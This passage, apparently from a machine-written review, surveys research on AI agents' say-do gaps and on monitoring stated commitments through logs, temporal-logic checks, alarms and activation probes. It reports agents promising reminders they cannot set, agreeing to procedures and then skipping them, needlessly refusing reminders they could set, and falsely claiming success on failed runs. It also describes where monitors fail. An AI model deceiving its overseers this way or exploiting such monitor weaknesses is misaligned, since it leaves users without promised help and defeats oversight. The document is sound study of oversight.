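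Telling the open-weight models when they would run and what they could remember cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. But when the models had a scheduler, the same information made no difference, and some still wrote "I'll remind you at 9 am" without using the scheduler. Firmer instructions to use the tool or decline removed more failures, but made models with a scheduler 8.8 points more likely to refuse reminders they could have set. Having the model rewrite the failed replies worked better, cutting failures by 42.5 points with no tools and adding less than one point of needless refusals with a scheduler. The rewritten replies are more honest, but the user still doesn't get a reminder.

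A promise is empty if the assistant has no way to keep it when it makes it, so the reply and the assistant's configuration are enough to detect one. Detecting a broken promise requires looking at what the agent does later. Empty promises therefore can't show whether a model has a commitment state. Even if the model internally marked "I'll remind you tomorrow" as its own commitment, nothing would run tomorrow that could use the mark.

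### Agreeing to a procedure

Other agents can do what they said they would do, but don't. This is a say-do gap. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) measures it for instructions about method, such as opening 50 files one at a time. The gap is the share of sessions in which the agent says it will follow the method minus the share in which it does. With the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and then used a batch-processing tool every time, a gap of 100 percentage points.

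The six models Shin tested, which newer ones have since replaced, complied at very different rates depending on the task.

| Procedure | Average compliance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Scan for personal data and mask it before analysis | 4% | 0–12% |
| Compare three sources individually before a verdict | 20% | 0–100% |
| Read a file and report on it before opening the next | 63% | 0–100% |
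| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards the text of a reply regardless of how the agent produced it. Writing reasons makes a reply look better, while masking data first doesn't. This explanation fits the table, but none of the experiments varied the training reward in this way. The shortcut tool explains only part of the pattern. Removing it raised compliance with individual reading from 0% to 75%, but agents still skipped masking in a task that never offered such a tool.

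The 0% for file reading calls for caution because Shin's example of the default wording, "check these files", doesn't specify a method. When the instruction included "do NOT batch read", four models complied 90–100% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 10% of the time and GPT-4o 0%. The study also has no runs in which an agent received the instruction without replying to it first, so it can't show whether agreeing made compliance more likely.

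### Can a reader detect the gap?

Shin also offers a proof that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. Let b be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't, and let y be what it wrote. The proof defines the gap as the part of behaviour that the text doesn't predict,

D = b − E[b | y],

where E[b | y] is the chance of compliance given the text. It then cites the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that analysing a text can't extract more information about the agent's behaviour than the text contains. This doesn't rule out that the text contains plenty. To get the result, Shin also assumes that D is statistically independent of y, from which it follows immediately that the text carries no information about D.

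The assumption that D is independent of the text is very strong for a yes-or-no measure. Suppose agents that write detailed replies follow the procedure 90% of the time, and agents that write vague replies follow it 10% of the time. D is then 0.1 or −0.9 after a detailed reply, and 0.9 or −0.1 after a vague one. The possible values of D depend on the text, so the assumption fails. It can hold only if every reply implies the same chance of compliance, which the proof was meant to establish, or if compliance can be predicted with certainty from each reply. With a finer measure of behaviour, D could be independent of the text in other cases, but a reader could still learn about the agent's behaviour from E[b | y], which is subtracted out of D.

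The experiment on readers is also inconclusive. Nine people judged 29 items from the text alone, and a majority of them recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three categories would have identified about five, so the readers were probably reluctant to call anything compliant. Language models averaged 40–53%, compared with 33% for random guessing, but always answering "compliant" would have scored about 52%.

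An agent can write "I will read each file individually" and then take a shortcut, so the sentence doesn't prove that it read them that way. The log of its tool calls can show whether it did.

### When every model sounds committed

Statements of commitment are even less informative when every model makes them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), Kang, Hsu and colleagues studied what happens when an operator replaces the model behind an agent but keeps its instructions and stored memories. Before each workplace scenario, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Another model rated the strength of the commitment in each answer from 1 to 5, and every answer in 5,760 runs scored at least 4.

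The agents then chose an action and faced pushback on it. In the standard set-up, Gemma4-31B ended up violating the policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%. Chance would not easily explain Gemma's lower rate, but nobody could have predicted it from the models' statements.

Kang and colleagues point out that their say-do gap is just the rate of violations, because every run counts as strongly committed. Without runs in which the agent made a weaker commitment or none, we can't tell whether stating a commitment had any effect. The agents also made their statements before they knew the scenario, and described only how they would treat policy in general, without promising anything to a particular person.

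The study doesn't test whether a new model would keep its predecessor's promises, because each model answered the question for itself. A different model couldn't reuse the old one's KV cache, so it would have to work out from the transcript what the agent had promised and to whom. The models in the workplace chat were in much the same position, since researchers had written the promise to Alice for them.

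## What oversight can rest on a model's stated commitments

Commitment-based oversight means asking a model to state what it will do, then using the statement to predict, check or constrain the model. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I will read the config file before I edit it." Its supervisor can trust the statement as a forecast and turn to other work, compare it with a log of the agent's actions, or read the agent's activations for signs that it is about to edit the file without reading it.

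Overseers can trust a model's forecast of its own actions only if something inside the model ties the statement to the later action. Reading activations is useful only if an internal signal appears before the action. Comparing the statement with the log works even if the model has no internal commitment state. For example, GPT-5-mini seemed to ignore its announcements in the games, but anyone with the log could see which ones it had broken.

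### Trusting the statement as a forecast

A model's forecast of its own behavior can come true without a commitment state if the same tendencies produce both the statement and the action. For this to happen reliably, the tendencies must be stable and the model must be able to report them accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure, and asked the models to predict the results.

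When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions correlated at 0.04 with its behaviour. Showing it the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking it what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well (0.28), and the average behaviour of the other models was a much better guide (0.53). Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A supervisor would therefore learn more about how an agent will behave from other agents' records than from asking the agent.

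Those questions were about general tendencies, whereas an agent that says it will read a file is predicting its next few steps. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intentions, for example about taking risks in a card game, and then the task itself in the same conversation. On three tasks involving deliberate choices, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was about 0.40, similar to results for people. Models' average correlations across all four tasks ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to act contrary to its answers.

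The link between models' stated intentions and their sycophancy collapsed when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. A supervisor who relies on an agent's stated intention to predict its behavior should therefore keep that statement in the agent's context. Even then, the prediction is least reliable when circumstances change after the agent makes the statement, which is when an internal commitment state would help most.

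### Comparing the statement with the log

Comparing a model's stated commitments with its actions requires only a reliable log and a statement clear enough to check. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then act with the plan in their prompt. A program checked whether the agents carried out every checkable step in order, allowing extra actions between steps. On three of the four benchmarks, none of the three models kept to its plan in more than 45% of runs, and Gemma did so in only 12% of software repair runs. In simulated household tasks, agents kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

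Some of these failures may come from vague plans. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with the program was modest, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed with each other hardly more (0.35). A statement is a poor standard if people can't agree on whether the agent kept to it.

"I will read the config file before I edit it" is easier to check because it names two actions and their order. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, developed a method called TRAC for monitoring rules of this kind, which extend over time. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for sequences of events, in which the agent's statement becomes

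¬edit U read,

or "no edit until a read". Their rules came from the task or from the researchers, but an agent's announcement could supply one too. The check would then run as follows:

1. Software outside the agent records the announcement and turns it into the rule.
2. After each action, a labeller decides which events have occurred. The labeller can be a small language model.
3. The program rewrites the rule to express what the agent still has to do. If the agent lists the folder's contents, the rule stays the same. If it reads the file, the rule becomes "true", and if it edits the file first, the rule becomes "false".
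4. The program reports that the agent has satisfied the rule, has violated it, or has done neither yet. A violation triggers the alarm.

If every label is correct, a reported violation is final, because nothing the agent does later can satisfy the rule. But the program can never report a violation of a promise without a deadline. "I will pay the invoice eventually" can still be kept however long the log grows, so the supervisor has to set a date. The program must also drop the rule if the person owed the promise cancels it, or it will report a violation when the agent respects the cancellation.

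In three simulated environments, including a delivery-planning task and a cooking game, TRAC with small models as labellers matched or beat frontier models that judged the logs directly. This comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. A separate test with artificial logs gives independent evidence against direct judging. Asked whether one event ever followed another, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and were almost guessing at longer gaps. Frontier models answered this question well but showed a similar decline with more complex rules. The failures at long gaps matter for promises because an agent may have to keep a promise long after making it.

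A check that runs only after an action can't prevent it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that each proposed action should be checked against everything the agent has done so far. For example, reading a database may be harmless, but emailing someone outside the company afterwards may leak what was in it. Their paper is conceptual, but Alamdari and colleagues tested an early warning of this sort. They sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within three steps. When the risk was high, the software chose among new samples, reminded the agent of the rule, or let a more cautious version of the model act. For every model in every environment, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

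### A say-do signal in computer use

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured a simpler kind of say-do gap in an agent that operated a desktop computer. The software records a gap when the agent's reasoning contains a phrase that suggests a change of strategy, such as "different approach", but its next action repeats one of the previous three. Clicks in nearly the same place count as the same action.

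The share of steps with a gap between what the agent said and what it did (the say-do signal) predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.686. The agent's output token count alone was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.802. Adding the say-do signal and two related signals to measures of the run's length raised the AUROC only from 0.794 to 0.797, which could easily be chance.

The researchers left the say-do signal out of their live alarm. The alarm combines six other signals, including how often the agent talks about changing course and how unusual the changes on the screen are, into a score S for each step. It then accumulates the scores:

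Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5).

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main setting. If every step scores 2.5, W rises by 2 per step and the alarm sounds at the ninth step. If the agent returns to normal after a few odd steps, W falls.

This alarm caught 42.3% of failed runs, with a median of 31 steps left, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful ones. These figures measure how well it detects failed tasks, so they don't show how well a similar alarm would detect broken commitments.

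### How many alarms are real

Even a detector that catches most broken commitments can produce mainly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 commitments and breaks 50 of them. A detector that catches 70% of the broken ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would raise 35 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment broken | 35 | 15 | 50 |
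| Commitment kept | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Of the 225 alarms, 35 are real, or about 16%. Catching every broken commitment would raise that share to 21%, because the 190 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% would leave 19 false alarms, and about 65% of alarms would be real.

Whether 190 false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If every alarm stops the agent, the detector is probably unusable. It is quite helpful if the alarms only select which log entries a person reads, since 225 entries chosen at random would contain only about 11 broken commitments. The reviewer still needs enough time to read the flagged entries. Kaptein and colleagues warn that people can end up approving requests without checking them when there are too many.

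The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often agents break their commitments. Among cases with a substantive tool call, *Lumen-bench* (2026) found say-do gaps in 3.19% in Spanish and 16.14% in Mandarin. At those rates, about 10% of the example detector's alarms would be real in Spanish and about 40% in Mandarin. In the computer-use study, about a fifth of the runs failed, and 30 of the 49 alarms were real. If only 5% of runs had failed, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about a quarter of the alarms would have been real.

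### Reading activations for a promise about to be broken

A log can show a forbidden edit only once the agent has proposed it, whereas activations might reveal it earlier. If a probe detects that the agent is about to edit the file, software can compare that with the promise in the transcript. This method doesn't necessarily require the model to have a commitment state. A monitor that instead looked for the promise losing its influence would require one, and its designers would have to know where the model represents it.

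In either case, the probe must work at a threshold that keeps false alarms low enough for practical use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predicted whether an agent would follow an unauthorised instruction in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a probe misses every case at a strict threshold. Two other monitors, set to allow 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, apparently because the test cases differed from those used to set the thresholds. Merrill and Srivastava's classifiers for turns to deception would need similar testing before anyone used them as alarms.

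Repeated checks make the problem worse. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an agent goes through ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A promise such as "I will leave that folder alone" applies at every step, so a monitor for it needs a much stricter threshold than a monitor that checks only once.

Probes can still help in practice, even though the full context determines the activations, because a text classifier rarely extracts everything the context contains. In Gao's test of detecting high-stakes requests, adding activations to a word-based classifier raised detection from 38% to 64%, with both classifiers' thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms.

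### Whether to ask for commitments

The best reason to ask an agent for commitments is that they give the supervisor a clear standard for judging what it does. Without the statement about the config file, nobody could tell whether an immediate edit departed from the plan. The statement is also a record an auditor can use later, whether or not it influenced the model.

Asking a model about a policy may also change its behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after a questionnaire asked them to evaluate it. But the questionnaire described the policy, so its wording could have had this effect whatever the models answered. Oota and colleagues' results suggest that stating a plan does little by itself. When its prompt included a declared plan, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 44% to 48% on the household tasks and fell from 38% to 36% on software repairs.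 The model did better when software enforced a planning structure. The best structure for each benchmark reached 92% on the household tasks and 44% on software repairs, although the 92% came from trying several plans and choosing the best attempt.

The main risk of asking is false assurance. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Houser in which people could tell promises from empty talk, but overestimated how often others would keep their promises and couldn't reliably tell which ones they would keep. Supervisors may make the same mistakes with agents, especially when every agent sounds committed. An agent's final report won't necessarily correct those mistakes. In the computer-use study, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs. Having a model review its own work could add the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

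Holding an agent to its statements can also make it follow a bad plan. In one document-editing task, Kumar and colleagues' agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on mistaken assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers gave it the right content. Its behaviour looked normal in both runs, so both would have passed a check on whether it had followed its plan.

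Rewarding an agent only for matching its actions to its plans would be risky, because it could also achieve a match by changing a correct plan to fit a wrong action. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore judge separately whether the plan is right, whether the action is valid and whether the two match. They trained a phone-app agent to keep a correct plan and fix an action that failed to carry it out, but not to change a valid action to fit a mistaken plan. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, their method raised the match between plans and actions from 83.7% to 89.7%, and the number of tasks solved from 70 to 80 out of 116.

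A supervisor can reduce the risk that an agent sticks rigidly to its plan by letting it ask to be released. If a config file the plan relies on turns out not to exist, the agent should say so and propose a new plan before it continues. The supervisor can then reserve the alarm for departures that the agent didn't disclose, though someone still has to judge whether the new plan is good.
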